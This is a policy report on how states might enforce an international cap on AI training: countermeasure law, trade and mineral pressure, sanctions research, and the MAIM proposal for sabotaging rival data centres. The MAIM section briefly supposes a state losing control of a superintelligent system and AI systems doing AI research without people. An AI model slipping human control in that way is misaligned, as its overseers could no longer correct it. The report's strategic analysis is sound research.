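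Mexico ran into this limit when it taxed certain soft drinks and argued that it was responding to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected its defence under trade law in 2005. American sweetener producers also brought claims as investors, and in 2007 one tribunal found that Mexico had not imposed the tax to induce American compliance and that the tax was disproportionate.

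Another tribunal ruled in 2008 that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against the United States could not take away. The tribunal also had no power to decide whether the United States had broken the agreement first, because the United States was not a party to the case. If a state answered an AI breach with trade measures, the leader's companies might likewise sue it before a tribunal that had no authority to examine the breach.

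The law is less settled on whether other countries may join in. After Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions at Britain's request. The International Law Commission considered such practice too limited to support a clear rule and left the question open. But under a multilateral training limit, every party might count as injured, since one state's breakout could change the position of all the others. A party that supplies chip-making equipment might then be able to act in its own right.

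### How arbitrators judged proportionality in 1978

Article 51 of the commission's text requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. The United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) shows how hard that comparison can be even when both sides' measures concern the same subject.

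The airline Pan Am wanted to fly from the American West Coast to Paris, switching in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France objected that its air agreement with the United States did not allow a change of aircraft size in a third country. On 3 May 1978, French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without unloading his passengers.

The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 31 May, its aviation regulator ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July, for as long as France barred the Pan Am service. The day before the order was due to take effect, the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that let Pan Am operate a limited number of flights in the meantime, and the order never took effect. The commission's later commentary wrongly describes the Air France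 flights as suspended.

The arbitrators voted two to one to uphold the American right to operate the service, as long as it was continuous. They also found unanimously that the United States had been entitled to retaliate as it did, though this second finding was advisory.

The arbitrators did not think it was enough to compare the two airlines' losses, because France's position also raised a question of principle that mattered for American air agreements with many other countries. On that basis, they found that the American measure did not appear clearly disproportionate, but they called this a "very approximative appreciation". One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted the method but thought serious doubts about proportionality remained.

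The arbitrators also warned that a countermeasure can provoke a further reaction and worsen the conflict. They said it should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

A response in the same field can still be disproportionate. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* compares the airline case with a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary refused to complete the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the treaty but held the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

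An in-kind response to a training breach can be measured in the same unit as the breach, FLOP. But there is no standard way to weigh FLOP against an export ban that costs the leader $10 billion. The wronged state could argue, as Article 51 allows, that the breach was grave and threatened an important interest. The ban could look modest if the run might give the leader a decisive advantage, but excessive if the run produces only a slightly better model. The wronged state would have to choose its response before anyone knew which was the case.

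### When trade law allows cross-retaliation

The WTO has more detailed rules on when a country may retaliate in another field. A member that wins a case must give the loser time to comply. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may suspend its own obligations only with permission from the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, and the suspension must be equivalent to the harm.

A state that wins a WTO dispute should first retaliate in the same sector as the violation. All goods count as one sector, so a country wronged over bananas could raise its tariffs on cars. If that is not practicable or effective, it may retaliate in another sector under the same agreement, for example by restricting tourism services in response to a violation in banking. If that does not work either and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different agreement, such as the one on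 intellectual property. Retaliating in another sector or under another agreement is called cross-retaliation.

Ecuador used this rule against the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, in a dispute over bananas that began in 1996. A WTO panel had found that Europe's revised import rules still violated trade law. Ecuador could not usefully respond in kind, since Europe did not depend on selling it bananas. Higher tariffs on other European goods would have done Europe little harm and would have raised the cost of machinery and materials that Ecuador's producers needed.

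In November 1999, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports* (2000), Ecuador asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million. These covered wholesale services and intellectual property, including rights in sound recordings, industrial designs and the protected names of regional products. Ecuador later put the total harm to its economy at $1 billion, but the arbitrators refused to consider more than the amount in its original request.

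The WTO arbitrators limited Ecuador's retaliation against the EU to $201.6 million a year, a figure that Agence Europe's *WTO authorises Ecuador to impose sanctions on the EU over bananas* (2000) attributed to diplomatic sources a few days before the award came out. They accepted that tariffs on machinery and materials would not be practicable or effective, but were not persuaded that the same was true of consumer goods. Ecuador could suspend intellectual property rights only for the part of the amount it could not reach through goods and services.

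Ecuador never used its permission to retaliate. In 2001 it reached a settlement, which a later WTO award describes, and Europe promised to replace its quotas and licences with a simple tariff by 2006. Ecuador's threat may have helped, but the United States was also putting pressure on Europe. It had requested retaliation worth $520 million in the same dispute, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS27*, and it imposed duties on European goods after arbitrators approved a smaller sum. Despite the settlement, Ecuador asked for another panel on European compliance in February 2007, as the USTR's *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas* records.

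Antigua and Barbuda had even less economic power when it won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling. It has about 100,000 people and imports many of its goods from the United States. Tariffs on those imports would have raised prices for its own population, and few American exporters would have noticed.

Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year, while the United States put the harm at $500,000. In December 2007, arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year and allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations. In calculating its figure, Antigua assumed the United States would have complied by opening its whole remote gambling market, but a majority of the arbitrators assumed it would have opened only betting on horse races.

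The Dispute Settlement Body gave its final authorisation in January 2013, but Antigua did not use it. In 2018 Antigua was still complaining at the WTO that the United States had neither complied nor agreed to a settlement. Antigua had gained no market access or compensation, whereas Ecuador had at least obtained a change in European policy.

Large economies can also get permission to retaliate across agreements. In a dispute over American subsidies to Boeing, an arbitrator in 2020 allowed the European Union to seek countermeasures of up to $3.99 billion a year. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group, these could cover goods, subsidies and services. The European Union imposed tariffs on American goods within weeks. Its market was large enough for ordinary tariffs to hurt the United States, so it did not need to retaliate through subsidies or services.

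### Why a training breach would be harder to price

The trade cases show that governments have agreed in advance to a form of cross-domain response, partly for countries that can't retaliate effectively in kind. They also show that this permission is of little use to a country without economic leverage. That would be a bigger problem for Russia than for China, though what the law permits doesn't determine how much damage either could do.

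The WTO's way of measuring harm would be difficult to apply to a training dispute. Trade arbitrators estimate how much more commerce a country would have had if the other side had complied. Antigua's case shows how much the estimate can depend on what arbitrators assume would have happened, even when they have market data. A state wronged by a forbidden training run would have to show what its security and its share of control over advanced AI would have been without the run. An arbitrator could not convert the illustrative payoffs in Gan's game into dollars. The parties could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on penalties beforehand.

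Trade procedures are also too slow for a breach like the hypothetical one, in which the run takes 116 days. Ecuador waited about four years from the start of its dispute to the award, and Antigua waited almost a decade from its complaint to its final authorisation. Even the airline arbitration, in which both governments wanted a quick ruling, ended 220 days after the incident at Orly.

WTO retaliation also works best against an ongoing policy. An unlawful tariff does new damage every month, and retaliation can press the other government to remove it. A training run may do most of its damage once, so if the leader already has the model, retaliation that begins a year later can penalize the leader but may not restore the wronged state's position.

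General international law is faster because a state does not usually need permission to take a countermeasure. The arbitrators in the airline case accepted that a state could act while a tribunal was still being set up. Trade may be an exception. The WTO requires prior authorisation for retaliation over breaches of its own agreements. It is disputed whether a state can suspend WTO obligations in response to a breach of another treaty, and the European Communities called the question difficult in the Mexican soft-drinks case. A state that broke WTO rules to answer a training breach would probably also invoke the WTO's national security exception.

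### Cyber operations below the use of force

A cyber operation could start within the response window if the wronged state has access to the right systems. Whether it is lawful depends partly on a dispute over sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) divides governments into three groups.

France and the African Union hold that a state violates another country's sovereignty whenever it accesses that country's computer systems without authorisation. Most Western states, including Japan, also treat sovereignty as a binding rule, but they find a violation only if the intrusion causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace. The United States has avoided a clear position, which leaves its intelligence agencies more freedom to operate abroad.

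Suppose the lagging state enters the leader's network and copies the weights of the forbidden model. On the French view, this is unlawful unless it meets the conditions for a countermeasure. On the view that an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it causes damage or loss of function, the copying may not be a violation, because the leader's system keeps working. Copying the model could then be easier to justify than disabling the chips, even though it gives the wronged state the capability that the agreement was meant to restrict.

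Most Western governments would count disabling the chips as a loss of function. The wronged state would then have to defend the operation as a countermeasure, and the law on countermeasures favours temporary interruption over lasting damage. The state might justify giving no advance notice by calling the operation urgent, but it would still have to demand first that the leader stop. That demand alone could prompt the leader to strengthen its defences.

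The leader's legal options depend on the same dispute. If the intrusion did not break international law, the leader has no right to answer it with countermeasures. Kurosaki points out that this is now awkward for the United States, which wants to protect its AI infrastructure from foreign intrusion but has not endorsed the rule that would most clearly make such intrusion unlawful. The United States could still impose sanctions and bring indictments. China would also be in an awkward position if it broke into an American data centre and called that lawful, because it has long promoted "cyber sovereignty".

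Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the French and African position, but this trend is contested. Such a rule would need consistent practice and acceptance as law among the states most affected, and some of the most capable cyber powers have not accepted it.

### Why a breach alone does not justify force

Countermeasures may not involve force or the threat of it. In *Guyana v. Suriname*, the tribunal rejected Suriname's argument in 2007 that its military threat was a lawful countermeasure. The invented missile alert could raise the same problem. A state may put its own forces on alert as a precaution, but telling the leader to stop training or face a strike would be a threat of force.

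A military strike would need a different legal basis. Article 51 of the UN Charter, not the commission's article of the same number, preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A company that trains a model in its own country's data centre does not ordinarily use force against anyone, even if the run breaks a treaty. The model may later give that country a dangerous capability, but a state can acquire dangerous weapons without attacking its neighbours.

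The case would change if the leader used the system for a cyberattack that killed people or caused destruction comparable to a bombing. Some governments also claim a right to act before an imminent attack. They would need evidence that an attack was coming, such as preparations to use the model against a particular power grid. A very large training run would not be enough by itself. An attack launched because the wronged state feared its position would be worse in a year would be preventive, and most states and lawyers regard preventive attacks as illegal.

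If the UN Security Council found a threat to peace, it could authorise force even without an armed attack. But the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, so the council could not act against any of them without that state's consent.

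## How much pressure can trade and supply restrictions apply?

A lagging state can use trade to hurt the leader without threatening force. The wronged state could slow the forbidden programme by withholding something it needs. It could make the leader lose more from the breach than the leader gains. It could also cut off supplies and offer to restore them if the leader returns to the limit.

Denying inputs has little effect on a run using chips already installed, but it could affect later runs much more. If the leader's stock of chips would otherwise double every six months, a complete stop to new chips for a year would leave it with a quarter of the compute it had planned. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, the leader's research would move at half the planned speed. Some chips would get through a real embargo, so these figures are an upper limit on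 its effect.

A penalty can arrive after the run has finished and still deter, as long as the leader expects it. Gan's illustrative payoffs give a rough idea of the size needed. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to a country and compliance 2.5, so a penalty that was sure to follow would have to exceed 0.7. If the leader saw only an even chance of being caught and punished, the penalty would have to exceed 1.4. In the same game, national survival is worth 1. Few trade measures could do that much harm, though a smaller penalty could deter a breach that offered less to gain.

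An offer to restore supplies has value only if the leader still needs them and believes they will keep coming. In return, the leader can stop a training run, delete a model or readmit inspectors, but its engineers will still know what they learned from the run.

### China's mineral controls in 2025

China's restriction of mineral exports in 2025 is the closest recent test of this kind of pressure between the two largest AI powers. It was part of a trade dispute, not a response to a breach, since neither country had promised to limit AI training.

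The most important controls covered rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong permanent magnets. China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines over 90% of them and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Some semiconductors require gallium, and China's share of primary low-purity gallium is even higher, at 99%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

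The dispute over minerals began in December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after President Biden expanded controls on chip technology. According to the IEA, China announced controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum in February 2025. By then President Trump had begun raising tariffs on China. They reached 20% in March, and on 2 April he announced a further 34%. Two days later, according to the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*, China announced its own 34% tariff and controls on rare earths. Within days, each side's additional tariffs on the other had risen to 125%.

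The United States also tightened its chip rules that spring. In April it told Nvidia to get a special licence before exporting the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and in May it required licences for some chip-design software, according to Caixin Global (2025).

China's April measure covered seven rare earths and required exporters to get licences, which officials issued slowly. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month because it lacked magnets. On 4 June, two months after the controls began, the European car suppliers' association CLEPA said several production lines had shut down. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests that the harm to Europe may have been a deliberate warning against siding with Washington.

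The shortage affected factories with small stocks within weeks. The best-known stoppages were at car plants, and there is no comparable record of an AI data centre having to halt a training run.

On 12 May, 38 days after China announced the rare-earth controls, both governments cut the additional tariffs from 125% to 10% for 90 days. They met again in London in June, and China agreed to resume rare-earth exports. Jacobs reports in *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* that the United States then lifted its restrictions on design software, less than six weeks after imposing them. In July Nvidia said it would resume deliveries of the H20.

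The dispute escalated again that autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later, according to the trade scholar Cui in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, China responded with controls on five more rare earths, on processing equipment and on certain rare-earth products outside China. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November.

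The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. Both governments suspended their newest export rules for a year from 10 November. The United States also cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%. China promised to buy soybeans and issue general licences for several minerals. Fortune (2025) reported that China would also drop investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain.

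The truce also covered a shortage of much simpler chips. In early October, after the Dutch government took control of the chip maker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. By the end of the month, Honda was cutting car production. China agreed to let the shipments resume and began granting exemptions in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*.

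### What China gained on tariffs and on chips

The mineral controls probably helped bring down the US tariffs, but they were not the only pressure. China was also charging a 125% tariff on American goods, American importers were losing suppliers, and the tariff announcements had shaken financial markets. Nobody can say how much the controls contributed to the May agreement. Some of the US tariffs later ended for an unrelated reason, when the US Supreme Court declared them illegal in February 2026.

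The link to chip controls is easier to trace. The American law firm Wiley writes in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule "in return for" China's delay of its October controls. The US reversal on design software also followed directly from a deal on rare earths.

The case of the H20 is less clear, because the administration may have allowed its sale to China without any pressure over minerals. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* places the decision within a wider American plan to keep China dependent on American AI technology. Nvidia had also lobbied for it.

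In all three cases the United States withdrew a measure it had introduced that same year but kept its older ban on the best chips. The day before the South Korean summit, Trump said he would discuss Nvidia's more powerful B30A chip with Xi, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025), but the published terms of the truce did not include it. Washington approved sales of the H200, which is faster than the H20, that December, though the truce had not required this.

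The 2025 concessions came within weeks, well inside a response window of several months. But a government gives up little by suspending an export rule, which it can restore later, whereas a leader that stopped a forbidden training run would give up a model it might consider decisive. The speed of these concessions is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a leader would stop training.

### The suspended controls in 2026

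Mineral exports did not return to normal after the truce. China kept its April 2025 licensing system, and Reuters' *China's Tight Control Over Rare Earths Remains Painful Legacy of Invalidated Tariffs* (2026) found in Chinese customs data that China was still limiting shipments in May 2026. American officials pressed China to relax the controls "with limited results", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations*. A leader that expected restrictions to continue after a deal would offer less for a promise to lift an embargo.

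In November 2026, both sides extended parts of the truce for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027, and China paused its October 2025 controls until the same day.

The new American rule on rented computing power came a week later. It applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute, which VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

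China had threatened to retaliate, but it extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It could have retaliated simply by letting the ban return on 28 November. Exporters still need licences, and sales to American military users remain illegal. The day after China announced the extension, the United States proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which it could raise to 40% if China broke the truce, according to UNN's *China threatened the US with a response to the new tariffs* (2026).

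China had kept its mineral leverage, but that leverage did not prevent another chip control. The rule might have been harsher without the leverage, though there is no way to check. China also had reason to fear losing more compute in a renewed fight. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips.

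### Russia and the suppliers of the chip industry

A leader can do little in a few months to replace China's refineries. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price, but their planned magnet plant was not due to open until 2028. Stockpiles offer faster protection, and the IEA's *Designing an effective strategic stockpiling system for critical minerals* (2026) discusses them as a defence against such controls. Traders can also get around a ban that names only one buyer. After the December 2024 ban, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply.

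Russia has less to withhold from the United States. Its most useful export for this purpose may be enriched uranium, since data centres need electricity and Russia supplied about a quarter of the enrichment that American reactors bought in 2023. But reactors usually refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and the United States has already banned Russian uranium, with waivers until the end of 2027. Russia also mines around 40% of the world's palladium, which goes mainly into car exhaust systems. Its gas gives it leverage over Europe but almost none over the United States, which exports gas itself.

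The suppliers of chipmaking equipment, memory and fabrication contribute more directly to the forbidden programme. If South Korea or Taiwan refused to supply it, most new production of AI chips would stop once stocks ran out. If the Netherlands withheld new lithography machines, output would not be affected for months, because new machines must first be installed and tested. The Netherlands could act faster by withholding spare parts and maintenance for machines already in use, but most of these are in Taiwan and South Korea, so those countries would be affected before the United States. Washington could also retaliate directly, because ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California.

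The judgments below assume that the United States is the leader and that the supplier stops deliveries completely. They are estimates of what would likely happen, since no government has tried such a cutoff.

| Supplier and product | Time until AI development suffers | Cost to the supplier | Other sources for the leader | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, processed minerals | Months or longer, depending on stocks | Small loss of sales, but possible loss of chips and rented compute | Stocks and rerouting soon, new refineries in years | Easy to lift, though buyers keep diversifying |
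| Russia, enriched uranium | A year or more | Low, since the American market is already closing | Western enrichment plants, which are expanding | Easy to lift, but the customer may be gone |
| Netherlands, lithography machines | Months for parts, over a year for new machines | High, with American parts at risk | Almost none for the most advanced machines | Deliveries can resume, but output takes time to recover |
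| South Korea, memory | Weeks to months | Very high, including American protection | Micron, an American company, for part of the supply | Fairly quick if factories keep running |
| Taiwan, fabrication | Weeks to months | Extreme, including American protection | Plants in Arizona, Samsung and Intel for a small part | Fairly quick if factories keep running |

China has more freedom than Taiwan or South Korea and more leverage than Russia, which is why its threats deserve the most attention.

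### What research on sanctions finds

Researchers have studied many cases of economic pressure besides the dispute over minerals, though none involved an AI training limit. The best-known collection is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg. The third edition, from 2007, covers 174 cases, mostly from the twentieth century, with some split to give 204 observations. By its count, sanctions were at least partly successful in 34% of these. The rate was 51% when the sanctions were meant to bring about a modest change in policy, and about 30% when they were meant to weaken the target's military or bring about another major change.

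Political scientist Robert Pape thinks these rates are far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes claimed in the previous edition, which covered 115 cases, and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had given in. He also excluded six as ordinary trade disputes, a category that would probably include the 2025 fight over minerals.

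Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. If sanctions weaken a government and an army then defeats it, Hufbauer and his colleagues may credit the sanctions with contributing, while Pape counts sanctions as successful only if they achieved the result without force. Pape's stricter test is more relevant to a state that wants to avoid escalation.

Looking only at imposed sanctions can make economic pressure seem weaker than it is. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions hurt it, so the targets that end up sanctioned are the more stubborn ones. The dataset *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions* also includes threats, and lists 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many American attempts at coercion ended at the threat stage, with larger concessions than when sanctions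 were imposed.

This makes trade penalties more useful for preventing a breach than for reversing one. If an agreement announced the penalties in advance and the leader broke it anyway, the leader would have already decided that it could bear them, so the wronged state would be dealing with one of the stubborn targets.

Sanctions that work also tend to take years. In the 1990 edition of their book, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott reported an average of about three years for successful cases and eight for failures. Three years is three times as long as the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause and more than nine times as long as the 3.86-month window two years into it. Some successes come within weeks, as the concessions of 2025 show, but a wronged state could not count on such a quick result.

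These results are even less encouraging for a lagging state, which would often be trying to coerce an economy as large as its own or larger. In most of the cases Hufbauer and his colleagues studied, the sender's economy was many times larger than the target's. China's economy is the closest in size to that of the United States, while Russia's is much smaller.

### Can a slow penalty still deter?

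Trade measures may be more useful before a breach than after one. A standing threat can work by persuading the leader, before a run starts, that cheating will leave it worse off in the coming years, so it does not have to stop a run already under way. Even evidence that arrives after the response window has closed can then be useful, because the wronged state can still impose the penalty.

Some observers think mineral controls already work as a deterrent. A research fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Domino Theory that China's controls on rare earths and American controls on chips create "mutual deterrence". The design of the two countries' truce supports this view. Both governments suspended their newest export rules for short periods instead of repealing them, so either could bring them back quickly. A scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai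 told The Straits Times that China keeps a "re-escalation switch".

Events since then provide some support for the theory. The Affiliates Rule stayed on hold for more than a year, and people familiar with the proposed American tariffs said the overall rate would not exceed the level agreed with China. The new chip rule of November 2026 counts against the theory, unless the United States would otherwise have gone further. Because deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, the evidence will probably remain ambiguous.

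Preparation weakens the threat of a supply cutoff. A leader that planned a breach in secret could stockpile supplies first, which would be easy for some minerals. The United States uses only around 20 tonnes of gallium a year, which would fit in a single shipping container. Other countries also look for new suppliers once they have seen a cutoff. China is trying to slow this with recent decrees that discourage foreign companies from moving their supply chains elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

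The deterrent is weakest against a leader that expects its breakout to succeed. Such a leader may believe that a much more capable AI system will help it find substitutes, repair the economic damage or force the other side to lift the embargo. A slow trade penalty has a better chance of changing the mind of a leader that trains slightly above the cap year after year, because that leader gains less each time and still needs foreign suppliers.

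## Could sabotage or military strikes stop the breach?

Sabotage could interrupt a forbidden run on chips already in use, possibly within days, whereas an embargo mainly affects chips the leader has yet to receive. The wronged state would need a way to damage the leader's data centres, but it wouldn't need comparable ones of its own.

Nobody has tried to enforce a training limit by sabotage, so the evidence comes from a debate among strategists, a simulation of attacks on compute and a few wartime strikes on commercial data centres.

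### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known version of the idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Because both outcomes threaten the rivals, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it succeeds.

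A worried state would start with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could move on to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres. If everything else failed, the conflict could spread to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt in other ways.

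The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to disable a project before it is finished, not to retaliate after an attack. That seems to suit a lagging state, since Russia, for example, could threaten an American training run without being able to train anything similar.

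For this to keep the peace, each state must be able to see what the other is building and tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. It also needs methods of sabotage that work, and both sides need to understand which projects would provoke an attack and how a conflict might escalate. The projects must remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places, so that an attack would put fewer civilians at risk.

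In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, and it is triggered by a bid for dominance rather than a broken promise. An earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky is closer to enforcing a training limit. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, he called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Its members would have to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a policy assumes that states can spot dangerous progress in time to interrupt it, and that interrupting it prevents the more capable system from being built.

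### How reliable would sabotage have to be?

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have pointed out that a leader loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged, so it may decide to take the chance and continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a leader determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. Rivals might also push it towards safer methods of development by tying their threats to the riskiest ones.

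Gan's illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for compliance and 3.2 for an unanswered breakout can show how often sabotage would have to succeed, although his game doesn't include it. Suppose successful sabotage returns both countries to the pause, but the leader has already paid the development cost of 0.8 instead of the pausing cost of 0.2. It then ends up with 1.9. If q is the chance that the wronged state detects the breach and stops it in time, cheating does not pay when

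3.2(1 − q) + 1.9q < 2.5.

This requires q to be above about 54%. If the wronged state detected only half of all breaches in time, even sabotage that never failed would not deter the leader.

If the attack also destroyed equipment worth another 0.8, as much as the whole cost of development, q would have to exceed only one third. Destruction therefore deters better than a temporary interruption, but it also gives the leader more reason to retaliate and is harder to justify as a countermeasure.

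### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each is to be true. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the state considering sabotage.

The first premise is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He gives this about 70%. An American lead could grow quickly once AI systems did AI research, and China has capable spies who would probably notice. However, nuclear weapons might protect China even from a superintelligent rival. Many influential people in China also doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence,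 and even good intelligence on American projects wouldn't reveal what an unprecedented technology could do.

If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it would attack and delay American AI development by at least six months at about 60%. His main reason is that China could not trust an American promise of restraint, because nothing would make the United States keep it once dominant. But China might hold back because it feared a war, or because it hoped to catch up by copying or stealing. He considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes.

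He also assigns a probability of about 60% to the last premise, that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China could offer to limit its own AI development in return. But American leaders might believe that China was bluffing, refuse to appear weak or continue training in protected data centres.

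The estimates multiply to about 25%. They also imply a 17% chance that China would carry out an effective attack and the United States would not back down. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would bring the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten would bring it to 15%. These are one researcher's judgments, with no comparable past cases to base them on.

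They also assume that no agreement exists. With a training limit in force, China could point to a broken promise, which might make it more willing to act and win it some support abroad. An American government that had once accepted the limit could return to it without devising a new settlement. But a government that had just secretly broken the limit would have shown that it was willing to take risks, and a small breach would be unlikely to convince China that it was about to lose everything.

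Delaney says Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has no other way to compete in AI. It also has little AI infrastructure that the leading country could destroy in return. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### How long would destroyed chips delay the leader?

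Even a successful strike might achieve less than it appears to. One simulation, whose code is public, estimates that destroying chips would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

The simulation starts with the effective compute needed to reach a certain level of AI. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the operations needed doubles the effective compute. The growth of the world's chip stock comes from a published forecast, and the countries' shares come mainly from Epoch AI's data. The simulation assumes that the United States closes off some smuggling and foreign rentals, so China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack. A model by the AI Futures Project determines how quickly a given amount of compute improves algorithms.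 The simulation removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches the same level of AI.

A single attack on half to nine tenths of a country's installed chips causes little delay, because new chips soon replace them. Suppose a leading country has 100 units of compute and expects to have 200 in six months. If an attack destroys 90 and deliveries continue on schedule, it will have 110 units after six months, far fewer than it planned but more than it had before the attack.

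Attacks on chip production can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early, before the leader has installed most of the chips it needs. Attacks on both production and installed chips remain effective for longer, and the delays are longest when the attacker also keeps destroying most of the new chips each month. None of the simulated attacks in the final year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

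The leader could also recover by using its remaining chips differently. In the simulation, the government gives nine tenths of the surviving compute to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. The company would otherwise have used up to 37% to serve customers. This reallocation almost cancels the effect of a single combined attack on data centres and chip production.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company has 20 of them, of which it uses 63%, or 12.6 units, for research. An attack destroys 80 of the 100 units. If the government then gives the company nine tenths of what is left, the company has 18 units for research, more than before the attack. The rest of the economy would lose nearly all its AI services.

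The simulation probably understates the effect in one respect, because it assumes that the leader keeps building data centres at the planned pace. Private investors might refuse to pay for new ones once another country had started bombing them. The simulation also leaves out attacks on anything other than compute, and it does not model whether a lagging state could carry out such strikes. The author estimates that they would involve several dozen targets and considers a Chinese attack of this kind on the United States almost infeasible. China would also damage its own supply of foreign chips if it attacked the factories that make them.

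A delay of one to five years could still be long enough to negotiate a return to the limit, but it would be less useful for catching up. In the hypothetical breach, an attack would have to delay the leader's 116-day run by 694 days, almost two years, for it to finish at the same time as the lagging state's 810-day run.

### What would count as a reason to attack?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that progress in AI, unlike a missile launch, usually isn't a single, unmistakable event. Whoever is ahead in AI could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

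Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest one threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out.

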